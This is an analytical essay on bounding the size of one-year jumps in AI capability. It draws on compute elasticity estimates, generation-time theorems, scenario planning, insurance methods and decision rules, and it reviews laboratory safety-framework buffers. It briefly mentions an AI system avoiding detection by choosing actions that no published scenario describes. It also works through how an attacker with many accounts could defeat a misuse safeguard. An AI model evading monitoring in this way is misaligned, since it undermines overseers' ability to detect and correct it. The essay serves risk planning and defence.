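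If the largest models also need 100 times as much compute to train, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before, while a researcher costs only twice as much. Experiments have become five times as expensive relative to labour, yet each researcher still gets the same number of them. Companies have not replaced any experiments with labour, so the elasticity is zero.

Both estimates have serious weaknesses. If raw compute were the right input, as the first estimate assumes, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should leave the result unchanged, but it changes the result completely. The second estimate relies on a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu lacked data for other companies and years, so they applied that ratio to all of them. As a result, the number of full-size experiments a company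 could run never changes in their data, and only its headcount varies. They warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

The checks are less reassuring than Whitfill and Wu suggest. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers their first elasticity estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the result qualitatively similar, but a cap exists only if the elasticity is below 1. In practice the difference would be small, because at half weight an elasticity of 0.89 gives a cap of about 325 times today's input.

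The dispute therefore depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that compute would probably prevent an explosion if they must, but that nobody knows whether they must. Forethought argues from history that they need not. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer full-size experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the stock of chips recently grew about 3.3-fold a year. At yearly growth of 4.5-fold and 3.3-fold, the number of full-size runs the chips could support would fall to about a fifth in five years.

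Growing training runs may also explain why progress kept its pace. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. In that case, progress could slow sharply if compute stopped growing. Whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones is also a key question in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*

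An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, vary the amount of AI labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes random compute budgets. The table shows that the variation must be large. If 100 times the labour with fixed compute raised research output fivefold, the elasticity could not be much below 0.8, assuming the formula holds.

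A partial test may already be under way. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The test isn't clean because the company's total compute also changed and the starting share may have been tiny.

The caps imply one-year limits if software supplies half of the usual 15 ECI points a year, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and compute keeps growing on trend. If software progress could at most double in speed, the year's gain could not exceed 22.5 points. A fivefold cap would allow 45 points and a 16-fold cap about 128. The second Whitfill and Wu estimate would allow no acceleration.

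The lowest of these limits already look doubtful. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. If the contribution from hardware had stayed the same, software progress would have tripled, which is more than the twofold cap that an elasticity of 0.5 implies. But at the low end of METR's interval the increase would be only 1.6-fold, and Anthropic may also have added compute faster than before. The evidence against this cap is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

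### The time each generation takes

AI systems improve their successors in rounds, and every round takes time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. His main theorem is about a singularity, which here means that a measure of capability passes every finite level before a fixed date. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. A singularity occurs if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

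Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other.

If the first round takes a month and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take two months, and even a fixed gain per round produces a singularity. If round n instead takes 1/n months, the total time grows without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, and no singularity can happen, however large the gains. The standard research equation leaves out this obstacle because it treats improvement as continuous, with no waiting between rounds.

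Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Designing better initial training takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Any minimum generation time, however short, rules out a singularity, because only finitely many rounds can fit into a finite period.

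Ruling out a singularity does little to limit capability gain within a single year. In the example where the nth round takes 1/n months, about 91,000 rounds fit into the first 12 months. A minimum of one month per round allows only 12, but if capability doubles in every round, it still reaches 2¹², or 4,096 times today's level. The table varies both assumptions.

| Shortest possible round | Rounds in a year | Gain if each round multiplies capability by 1.5 | By 2 | By 10 |
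|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 2.3 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 months | 4 | 5.1 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 1 month | 12 | 130 | 4,096 | 1 trillion |

If capability means effective compute and each tenfold increase is worth 15 ECI points, the 4,096-fold gain is about 54 points. The fourfold gain in the top row is too low to serve as a limit, since effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year. Among the entries for doubling, the lowest limit that fits the record is 16-fold, or about 18 points.

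The theorem does not limit the gain per round to a doubling. In one of Ord's cases, each round adds the square of current capability. Starting from 1, the sequence runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 10 trillion, which takes half a year at one round a month. Capability stays finite at every date, and no physical system would follow this growth for long, but a minimum generation time does not prevent it.

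Burtsev derives a limit by fixing the strength of the feedback as well as the delay. In his model, a small extra gain in capability leads to further gains after a delay, and the extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R per delay, where R is the ratio of feedback strength to growing difficulty. Adding researchers or compute brings the system closer to this limit but can't push it past. If R is 2, the extra gain can grow at most fourfold in a year with a half-year delay, or 4,096-fold with a one-month delay.

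A speed limit based on generation time therefore assumes that every important improvement must pass through some slow step and that no single round can gain more than a known amount. The second assumption is harder to defend, because the record of ECI gains could not establish a maximum gain for one round. The first would fail if developers got large gains without the slow step. In a small example, OpenAI tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any training by changing two settings, although the change drew out an ability the model already had.

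Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the later stage in which models learn from automatically graded tasks. Those reports would show whether generations are still getting shorter, but not whether growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on the whole future path rather than any finite stretch of it. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, capability would multiply about 310-fold in a year but never reach infinity.

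A very large jump also does not require a singularity. If automated research ran ten times as fast as human research and never accelerated further, it would still produce ten years of progress each year, or about 150 ECI points.

### Chips, power and construction

The argument from physical construction gives the firmest numbers of the three, although they cover only part of progress. Suppose a developer uses a tenth of its research compute for final training runs, the estimated share at OpenAI in 2024. Over the next year it increases its research compute 3.3-fold, in line with growth in the total stock of chips, and puts all of it into one run. That run would use 33 times as much compute as the previous year's final runs combined.

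A 33-fold increase adds about 23 ECI points, compared with about 8 for the ordinary 3.3-fold growth. A longer run would not raise the figure, because the run already uses every chip for the whole year. The developer could go somewhat further by taking chips away from customers or renting them from rivals. However, the run would leave no chips for experiments, so a company can't get the largest possible gains from both hardware and AI-driven research in the same year.

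Total electricity supply is unlikely to set a tighter limit over one year. AI chips use at most about 0.3% of the world's supply, so even if their consumption grew as fast as the stock of chips, it would reach only about 1%. Shortages are more likely at particular sites, which need grid connections, cooling and buildings. Cunningham and colleagues think power, capital or economic growth could constrain compute over several years. Better AI also brings in money for more chips, but they expect this feedback loop to be slower than the one through software.

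The 23 points limit only the hardware contribution. Software can raise effective compute on existing chips, so construction limits total progress only if stronger AI also needs much more hardware. Burtsev's model, published in September 2026, explores that case. It sets thresholds for AGI and artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) on a capability scale, and assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI. It defines physical headroom as the compute available on the date software alone would reach AGI, divided by the compute AGI needs.

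Burtsev assumes that available compute grows by about 28% a year, which he describes as a scenario, not an estimate. The table shows how long after that date the chips could support superintelligence, with another column for growth at the recent 3.3-fold rate.

| Physical headroom | Wait at 28% growth a year | Wait at 3.3-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 15.6 years | 3.3 years |
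| 0.75 | 19.6 years | 4.1 years |

In Burtsev's scenario with weak self-amplification, software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. With a headroom of 8, the chips are ready before the software and cause no delay. With a headroom of 2, they delay superintelligence by almost four years. With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough compute even for AGI when the software is ready, so both AGI and superintelligence are delayed.

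At the recent growth rate, none of the three waits would delay that scenario. But in his fastest scenario, software needs only about five months between the thresholds, and chips would take at least two years to catch up, even with a headroom of 8. Construction therefore matters most for the fastest jumps, where the forecaster most wants a limit.

The argument's weak point is the assumed 100-fold requirement, because Burtsev chose it for illustration. If new algorithms let superintelligence run on twice the compute that AGI needs, a headroom of 2 would be enough on the first day and construction would impose no delay. The argument would also fail if a developer made several years' worth of progress on a fixed stock of chips. Growth in the chip stock well above 3.3-fold a year would weaken it too, but such a jump is unlikely within one year because new factories take time to build.

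A forecaster can therefore defend a limit of about 23 points on hardware's share of one year's gain, provided that developers don't redirect large amounts of compute from elsewhere. She has no comparable limit for software. If software progress requires experiments, the enormous run would halt it, and 23 points would be close to that developer's whole gain for the year. If it doesn't, AI researchers might need so few chips that software could keep improving during the run.

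### Limits that people impose

The limits discussed so far would hold regardless of anyone's choices, but governments and companies could also impose one. Ord's list of possible restrictions on AI-driven research includes a maximum capability increase per month and compulsory pauses at set capability levels. A maximum of two ECI points a month, for example, would limit gains to 24 points a year. This limit would not depend on assumptions about elasticities or generation times, but it would require developers to comply and evaluators to measure each model's capability correctly.

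Some limits that look physical are partly choices. A developer may spend weeks testing a model before using it for research, which lengthens each round of improvement, but it could drop those tests if a rival pulled ahead. A data centre may wait for a permit that a government could waive. A forecaster who treats such delays as fixed will set the speed limit too low for a race between developers, when an accurate limit matters most.

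A forecast should therefore include the probability that an imposed limit will hold. Suppose the chance of a gain above 30 points in a year is 2% without a limit, and a two-point monthly maximum, which would cap the annual gain at 24 points, has an 80% chance of holding all year. If breaches are unrelated to how fast progress could be, the limit lowers the chance to 0.4%. But a developer has the strongest reason to break the limit when a large jump is within reach. If someone broke it in every year that would otherwise have had a gain above 30 points, the chance would stay at 2%.

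## Bounding with scenarios

Planners who cannot justify a maximum can still agree on a severe case and prepare for it. UK government risk planners call this a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst version of an event after excluding highly unlikely variations. American flood engineers have designed for a severe case for more than 75 years and have officially treated it as a physical maximum.

### From the largest possible storm to a very rare one

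American engineers design high-hazard dams and nuclear power plants to withstand the flood from the "probable maximum precipitation". This is officially defined as the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible in theory for a given duration, area, place and time of year. To estimate it, analysts select great storms from the record that could have struck the site, adjust for mountains, and scale up each storm's rainfall to match the moistest air that could have fed it. For example, if a storm dropped 500 mm of rain from air holding 50 mm of water, and the air there could have held at most 65 mm, analysts multiply 500 by 65/50 to get 650 mm.

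The US National Academies, in *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound. Storms have exceeded some of the estimated maximums. The estimates also depend heavily on judgement. A century ago, engineers planning flood defences in Ohio excluded a much larger North Carolina storm because they believed such storms could not cross the mountains. Estimates for much of the eastern United States still depend on how far analysts are willing to move a single Pennsylvania storm of July 1942, whose record rainfall was measured in a mason jar.

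The committee therefore recommended redefining probable maximum precipitation as the depth of rain, for a given duration, place and area, that has an extremely low chance of being exceeded in any year under a stated climate. The value would no longer be defined as a limit, and it could change with the climate.

Someone then has to choose an acceptable probability. Rough assessments put the chance of exceeding today's estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, so applying a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year to all of them would expose roughly two dams a year to catastrophic failure. The National Academies expect that society would reject that rate, and they want federal and state agencies to write guidance on an acceptable one.

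The estimate is as hard to make under the new definition as before, because rainfall records cover decades or perhaps a century. The committee's answer is to run detailed climate models many times and estimate the rare storms from the simulations. AI forecasters have no equivalent, because their models of automated research give conflicting results even on whether progress would speed up or taper off.

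The old standard still worked well in practice, according to the National Academies. A severe enough case can protect people even if the theory behind it is wrong. But flood engineers could draw on hundreds of storms, while the forecaster has 25 ECI gains.

### Building a severe case for AI

The forecaster starts with a variable and a period, for example the gain in the best ECI score over the next 12 months. Like the new rainfall definition, her definition should state the conditions it assumes, such as continued growth in computing power and no legal limit on development.

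She fixes the probability before the size, because if she chose the size first, she might settle on a jump that existing safeguards can handle. In her original table, officials who accept a 0.5% chance a year of a larger gain would prepare for 45 points. If that chance stayed the same, there would be about a 5% chance of at least one larger gain within ten years. Officials who want no more than 1% per decade need a yearly chance of 0.1%. Extending her curve at the same rate gives a severe case of about 62 points.

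Next she writes the causal path, the sequence of events that would produce the gain. Suppose hardware and software normally contribute 7.5 points each, and hardware does so again. To reach 45 points, software has to contribute 37.5, five times its usual amount. In her scenario, AI agents gradually take over a developer's experiments, and software adds 2 points in the first quarter, then 6, 12 and 17.5 in the next three. In the last quarter, software improves about nine times as fast as usual.

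Writing the path out shows what it assumes. If scarce computing power held software progress to five times its usual pace, the last two quarters of this scenario would be impossible. The developer could still gain 45 points, but only by keeping up the full fivefold pace from the first day.

People other than the writer should then estimate how likely the path is. Their estimate also tests her curve. This path is only one way to gain more than 45 points, so its probability must be lower than the 0.5% she gave to all such gains. If the others put it at 3%, either their estimate is too high or her tail is too thin.

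Finally, she considers gains beyond the severe case of 45 points. On her curve, these average about 56 points, and one in 64 exceeds 90. A safeguard that works up to 45 points and then fails completely is much worse than one that weakens gradually, but planning only for gains up to 45 points doesn't reveal the difference.

### Separating storytellers from underwriters

*Dark Speculation* borrows from insurance to develop the idea of separating these jobs. Under a US terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. Insurers work out the property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers.

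The paper proposes a similar process for frontier AI. One group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks professionally, estimates how often each would happen and how much it would cost. The organisers publish each scenario with its estimates, and the process repeats indefinitely. Each new scenario lets analysts price an event that nobody had imagined before.

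In the loss model, catastrophes of a given kind arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes a random loss with mean ξ and standard deviation s. The total yearly loss has mean λξ and variance λ(s² + ξ²).

Suppose underwriters expect one such event every 50 years, with an average loss of $10 billion and a standard deviation of the same size. The yearly loss then averages $200 million, but its standard deviation is $2 billion because the losses fall in a few years. An analyst who relies on past events might have only a 30% chance of thinking of this one. On average, she would count $60 million a year and miss $140 million.

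The model assumes that the average loss is finite, so it can't handle the heaviest tails. It also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, although others may learn from one successful attack how to repeat it. An exact scenario, such as a particular bomb on a particular corner on a particular day, has almost no chance of coming true, so underwriters have to price the class of events it stands for. If two scenarios belong to the same class, adding their losses counts the class twice.

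Separating the groups is meant to correct exaggeration, since underwriters can assign a very low frequency to a terrifying story. In the formal model, this works if the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined catastrophe grows. *Dark Speculation* assumes that underwriters can achieve this but offers no evidence. Terrorism insurers can study past bombings, but nobody has claims data on a catastrophe caused by frontier AI. Random errors in the loss estimates would widen the uncertainty without changing the average, but an error shared by all the underwriters would remain in the total.

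Publishing every story could also help malicious people, or help an AI system avoid detection by choosing actions that no story describes. The paper suggests keeping some stories private, though this would make it harder for analysts to pool what they know.

### Working backwards from a failed safeguard

A severe scenario shows whether a safeguard withstands one chosen jump. A reverse stress test, a method that bank regulators use, finds the point at which the safeguard fails. A bank starts from its own failure and works back to the events that could cause it. A forecaster can similarly find the smallest jump that defeats a safeguard and estimate the chance of a jump at least that large, without knowing the largest jump possible.

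Suppose a developer worries about a harmful project that takes a skilled person 400 hours. Its best model has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours, and its safeguard is to close any account after one failed attempt at the project. The forecaster counts the safeguard as defeated once an attacker has an even chance of finishing the project before running out of accounts.

With one account, the attacker needs a model with a 400-hour horizon, 40 times today's. That is 5.3 doublings, or about 27 ECI points at five points per doubling. With more accounts, the attacker can accept a lower success rate on each attempt. If today's model makes mistakes at a constant rate, it completes 62-hour projects about 1.4% of the time, so 50 attempts give about an even chance of success.

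| Accounts the attacker can open | Success rate needed per attempt | Longest project within reach today | Gain that defeats the safeguard | Chance of that gain within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 hours | 27 points | 4% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 39 hours | 17 points | 33% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 62 hours | 13.5 points | Over 50% |

Against an attacker with 50 accounts, the safeguard would probably fail in an ordinary year, even without a jump. The developer can also use the test to find what to fix. For example, identity checks that limit each attacker to one account would raise the breaking point from 13.5 points to 27.

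It is also easier to assign a probability to the breaking point than to the far tail. The bell curve and the heavy-tailed curve that fitted the same expert answers give probabilities of about 6% and 9% for a gain above 27 points, but their probabilities for a gain above 45 points differ by a factor of more than 300.

The weak part of the test is the link between capability and failure. If the project takes an expert 100 hours, a gain of about 17 points is enough even with one account, and the chance of failure rises from 4% to about 35%. The safeguard could also fail after a smaller jump, or without a new model, if an attacker found better settings, as OpenAI did on ARC-AGI-3. The test covers only the safeguards and attacks that someone thought to list.

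### How published scenarios set their extremes

Most published AI scenarios describe a level of capability at a future date, and few give a probability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, describes four classes of future, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, based on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends. In the fastest class, AI systems match or surpass people in cognitive tasks by 2030, and its variants include superintelligence. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four classes, and they assign no probabilities.

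Their labels can mislead readers about how severe each class is. In the class where progress "continues", AI systems can do many digital tasks that take people a month. The longest 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. If it doubled every seven months, the historical rate that Hobbs and colleagues report, it would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2029. At the four-month doubling time that METR's later data suggest, it would do so around April 2028. The comparison is rough because time horizons mostly measure software work, but a planner who treats this class as the middle case may be preparing for slower progress than the current trend.

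In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK Government Office for Science defines extreme outcomes for each uncertainty separately. For the original edition, researchers chose five uncertainties, such as capability and global cooperation, and defined two "plausible but extreme" outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update uses six uncertainties and again has five scenarios. In the most extreme, Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030.

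Voting for diversity selects scenarios that teach planners something, rather than a case with a known chance of being exceeded. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, also chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly for their variety, and they run from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. Such sets are useful for testing whether a policy works in very different worlds, but they don't help an official decide how much to spend on preparing for the worst one.

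Bengio and colleagues come closer in the second *International AI Safety Report* by citing the pilot survey's probabilities of a threefold speed-up. But those probabilities apply to a milder case than the report's most extreme scenario, in which decades of progress happen within years.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in 2025, tells one detailed story in which AI systems at a fictional American company take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by about the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the leading developers race and one in which they slow down. The forecasters wanted to describe concretely what they thought could plausibly happen. They were not trying to find the worst case, and they did not intend the scenario as an upper bound. Its main strength is its causal path, because readers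 can check each step against events.

RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommends giving priority to demanding scenarios for which governments have made few preparations. It proposes signs that should make planners reconsider their slower scenarios, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research, but it sets no size for the severe case. It also argues that preparing for a difficult scenario often produces tools that help in easier ones, which is a good reason to include a severe case even if its probability is very uncertain.

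### How a severe case can mislead

People easily come to treat the worst scenario in a set as the worst that can happen. The word "maximum" encouraged this mistake with rainfall, and a set of four or five AI scenarios encourages it too, because the fastest one looks like the upper limit. *Dark Speculation* describes a related error, the "Lucretius problem", which is the belief that nothing can be worse than what has already happened. Planners can make people less likely to mistake the worst scenario for a limit by naming it after its probability. Unlike "the worst case", the name "the jump we expect to exceed once in 200 years" makes it clear that larger jumps are possible.

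Vivid detail makes a scenario more believable but less probable. If a path to a large jump has five steps, each with a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has only a 17% chance. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its scenario included the first group's event. Underwriters can guard against this error by estimating the probability of each step given the earlier ones, then multiplying.

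Detailed scenarios can also make people too relaxed. If the forecaster persuades officials that one elaborate path to a jump has only a 0.02% chance, they may dismiss the jump itself, even though twenty-five separate paths with that chance would add up to 0.5%.

Scenarios that look different may also all depend on the same assumption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* largely assumes that today's pattern of investment and improvement will persist, and it does not develop a scenario of long stagnation. The scenarios from the Government Office for Science leave out any intervention by the UK government, which is sensible for testing policies but makes them poor forecasts. AI capabilities keep improving even in the slowest of them, whereas Hobbs and colleagues include a plateau. Separate exercises may share sources as well. Hobbs and colleagues thank the writing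 team of the *International AI Safety Report* for its input, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

A planner can list what each scenario assumes, then reverse any assumption that appears on every list. Suppose the forecaster has written paths to gains of 15, 30 and 45 points, and in all three the developer releases its new models as soon as they are ready. Reversing that assumption gives a fourth scenario, in which the developer uses its best model privately for nine months. Outsiders would see an ordinary year, and officials would not switch on any safeguard they had planned to use after a jump in the public ECI record.

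## Making decisions when the tail has no cap

Officials who have agreed on a severe case still have to decide how much to spend preparing for it, which depends on how much harm a jump would do. The forecaster's curve covers only capability, so she has to add an assumption about harm. That assumption can determine whether her expected loss (the probability-weighted average over all outcomes) is finite.

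Her tail has an infinite average when measured in time horizon, so her expected loss would also be infinite if harm grew in proportion to the horizon. If harm grew only with the square root of the horizon, each further 15 ECI points would add about 30% less to the expected loss than the previous 15, and the total would be finite. Nobody has measured how harm grows with capability.

### How the cut-off determines the average

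Suppose a loss is always at least 1, in units of $1 million, and the chance that it exceeds x is x^(−α). Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution and α its tail index, which equals Newman's exponent minus one. The average is α/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. An analyst who wants a finite figure can set a cap L and count every larger loss as L. The average is then

1 + (L^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

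| Cap on the loss | Average with tail index 0.9 | Average with tail index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ ($1 billion) | 11 | 2.9 |
| 10⁶ ($1 trillion) | 31 | 3.0 |
| 10⁹ ($1 quadrillion) | 70 | 3.0 |

The cap hardly affects the average loss when the tail index is 1.5, but when the index is 0.9, raising the cap from $1 trillion to $1 quadrillion more than doubles the average, even though only about one loss in 250,000 exceeds $1 trillion. The median loss at that index is about $2.2 million under every cap. An expected loss of $31 million therefore mostly reflects the analyst's choice of cap, and no realistic set of past losses could show whether that choice was right.

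### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much consumption a society should give up today to guarantee one more unit in the future. Under conditions he considered realistic, the answer had no limit. He called this result the dismal theorem.

The argument starts from the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. In a common version, cutting consumption to a tenth makes an extra dollar worth 100 times as much. Weitzman also assumed that people must estimate how uncertain the future is from limited data. Even if the underlying risk follows a bell curve, not knowing its spread gives their forecast a power-law tail. As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra dollar then rises faster than the probability of those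 outcomes falls.

A simplified example shows how the sum grows:

| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| One hundredth | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| One thousandth | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each worse outcome adds ten times as much to the sum as the one before, so the sum grows without limit. Weitzman made the sum finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he linked to the value people place on survival. His answer then depended heavily on that minimum.

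William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if people are strongly averse to risk, the tail is very heavy, and society cannot learn about the danger and correct its course in time. He also objected that the usual formula implies paying almost anything to remove a tiny chance of zero consumption, which no society does.

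In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck challenged the assumption that an extra dollar can become infinitely valuable. He showed that any limit on that value makes the expected value finite, however heavy the tail. With a limit of 10,000 in the example, the sum is about 12. A 20% chance of consumption falling to a tenth, with no chance of anything worse, gives 20. So a thin tail can justify more spending than a heavy one, and a case for strong policy may rest on fairly likely bad outcomes.

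Weitzman's point about limited data applies to AI because forecasters have only 25 ECI gains from which to estimate a spread. Nordhaus's condition about learning also applies. Officials can correct their mistakes if capability rises slowly compared with the time needed to test models and add safeguards, but not if it jumps before they can respond.

The theorem fits human extinction less well, because nobody would be left to receive the extra dollar and because the loss is finite. It is more useful to ask how much to pay to lower the probability of extinction. If an analyst counts only the roughly eight billion people alive, cutting that probability by 1 in 10,000 saves 800,000 lives on average. If the analyst also counts future people, and assumes that humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size with 80-year lives, the same cut saves about 10 billion lives. The two answers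 differ by a factor of about 12,500, whereas the median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of about eight on the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Whom to count is an ethical choice that better forecasts of capability won't settle.

A finite worst loss simplifies the forecaster's job. If a 60-point gain were enough to cause the worst outcome, larger gains could do no more harm. She would need to know the chance of a gain above 60 points, about 0.125% a year on her curve, but not the largest possible gain.

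### Comparing decision rules

Suppose officials can buy one of three safeguards, each of which fails completely if the year's gain exceeds its design level. The table shows each safeguard's yearly price plus expected loss, under two assumptions about the cost of a failure.

| Works for gains up to | Price | Chance of a larger gain | Total if a failure costs $5 billion | Total if a failure costs $50 billion |
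|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | $20 million | 2% | $120 million | $1,020 million |
| 45 points | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $300 million |
| 60 points | $100 million | 0.125% | $106 million | $163 million |

Officials who minimise expected loss under a stated cap would choose the 45-point safeguard if the cap is $5 billion and the 60-point one if it is $50 billion. This rule uses all the available information, and anyone can see how the cap affected the choice. However, officials have to defend a figure for the worst loss.

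A limit on exceedance probability avoids that figure. Officials who accept a 1% chance of failure each year buy the 45-point safeguard, and those who accept only 0.2% buy the 60-point one. Flood engineers are moving towards this rule. However, a failure costing $5 billion and one costing $5 trillion count the same under it, unless officials set a stricter limit for worse failures.

Minimax regret uses no probabilities. The regret of a choice is how much more it costs than the best choice would have cost, given what happened. If a failure costs $5 billion, the 30- and 45-point safeguards could each leave officials with a regret of nearly $5 billion. The regret for the 60-point safeguard is at most $80 million, the amount wasted if the gain stays below 30 points. The rule selects the 60-point safeguard because its largest possible regret is the smallest.

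Minimax regret doesn't fully avoid the problem of the unknown tail, because its answer depends on which safeguards and gains officials list. Suppose a new safeguard becomes available that works for gains of up to 90 points and costs $300 million. Buying only the 60-point safeguard could then cause a regret of $4.8 billion, so officials would switch to the new one, even though the chance of a gain above 60 points is about 1 in 800. By the same reasoning, they would pay up to about $2.5 billion for it. Minimax regret makes most sense when every outcome on the list is a serious possibility, and deciding whether that is true requires a rough judgement of probability.

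Under another common rule, developers act before a model reaches a dangerous level, leaving a margin as large as the biggest gain they expect before the next test. This requires a forecast for only a few months, which is much easier to defend than a permanent upper limit.

### Working out a margin

A basic margin is the usual pace of progress multiplied by a plausible speed-up and by the time during which capability can rise unchecked. That time includes the interval between tests and the delay before safeguards start working. A usual pace of 15 ECI points a year is 1.25 points a month. The illustration below assumes that safeguards take one month to start working.

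| Time between tests | Margin at the usual pace | At twice the pace | At three times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.5 points | 5 points | 7.5 points |
| 3 months | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points |
| 6 months | 9 points | 18 points | 26 points |

The upper end of METR's range for Anthropic is three times the usual pace. A developer that tests every three months and wants to allow for that pace should switch on its safeguards once a model comes within 15 points of the dangerous level. If it allowed only five points and progress tripled, the model could pass that level by 10 points, a fourfold increase in time horizon, before the safeguards were working.

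The formula assumes capability rises smoothly, but it rises in steps as new models are released. The largest single gain in the ECI record was 6.1 points, so one release could exceed a five-point margin in a day. The forecaster might add six points for such a step, and more for measurement error or abilities the testers failed to elicit. Her margin would then exceed 21 points, which is well over a year of ordinary progress. Testing monthly would reduce it to about 14 points.

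### Buffers in the early laboratory frameworks

The first safety frameworks from AI companies contained margins of this kind, measured in effective compute. In the September 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute during training, and every three months to catch later improvements. It aimed to set its warning tests so that a model that triggered them would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests after every doubling. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is additional training of a finished model.

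At 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase, Anthropic's testing interval was about 9 points and its buffer about 12, so a model that narrowly passed one test would be tested again before it could cross the whole buffer.

Measuring the interval between tests in effective compute also protected the margin if growth sped up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months. At three times that rate, it takes about two and a half months, and the developer keeps the same margin by testing more often. Google DeepMind still relies on similar reasoning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, it plans for capabilities that could arise "during the next several scales" and leaves more powerful ones for later.

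The weak point was measuring effective compute. If a developer believed it had grown fourfold when it had grown eightfold, the model could pass through the entire sixfold buffer between tests. Published estimates of software progress differ by more than this factor of two.

A margin also has to trigger some action. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." A personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did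 not make similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, five of them from February to July 2026. Officials who rely on such a margin therefore need to estimate the chance that the company will change it before it matters.

### Triggers for faster AI research

Companies now also define triggers for AI that speeds up AI research. These triggers matter for tail risk because faster research could make every other margin too small.

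OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

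The speed test for Critical would trigger late. If progress ran at five times the usual 15 points a year, ECI would rise by nearly 19 points in the three months that OpenAI might need to confirm the acceleration. The company would then have to rely on the other test, which is to recognise a superhuman researcher directly.

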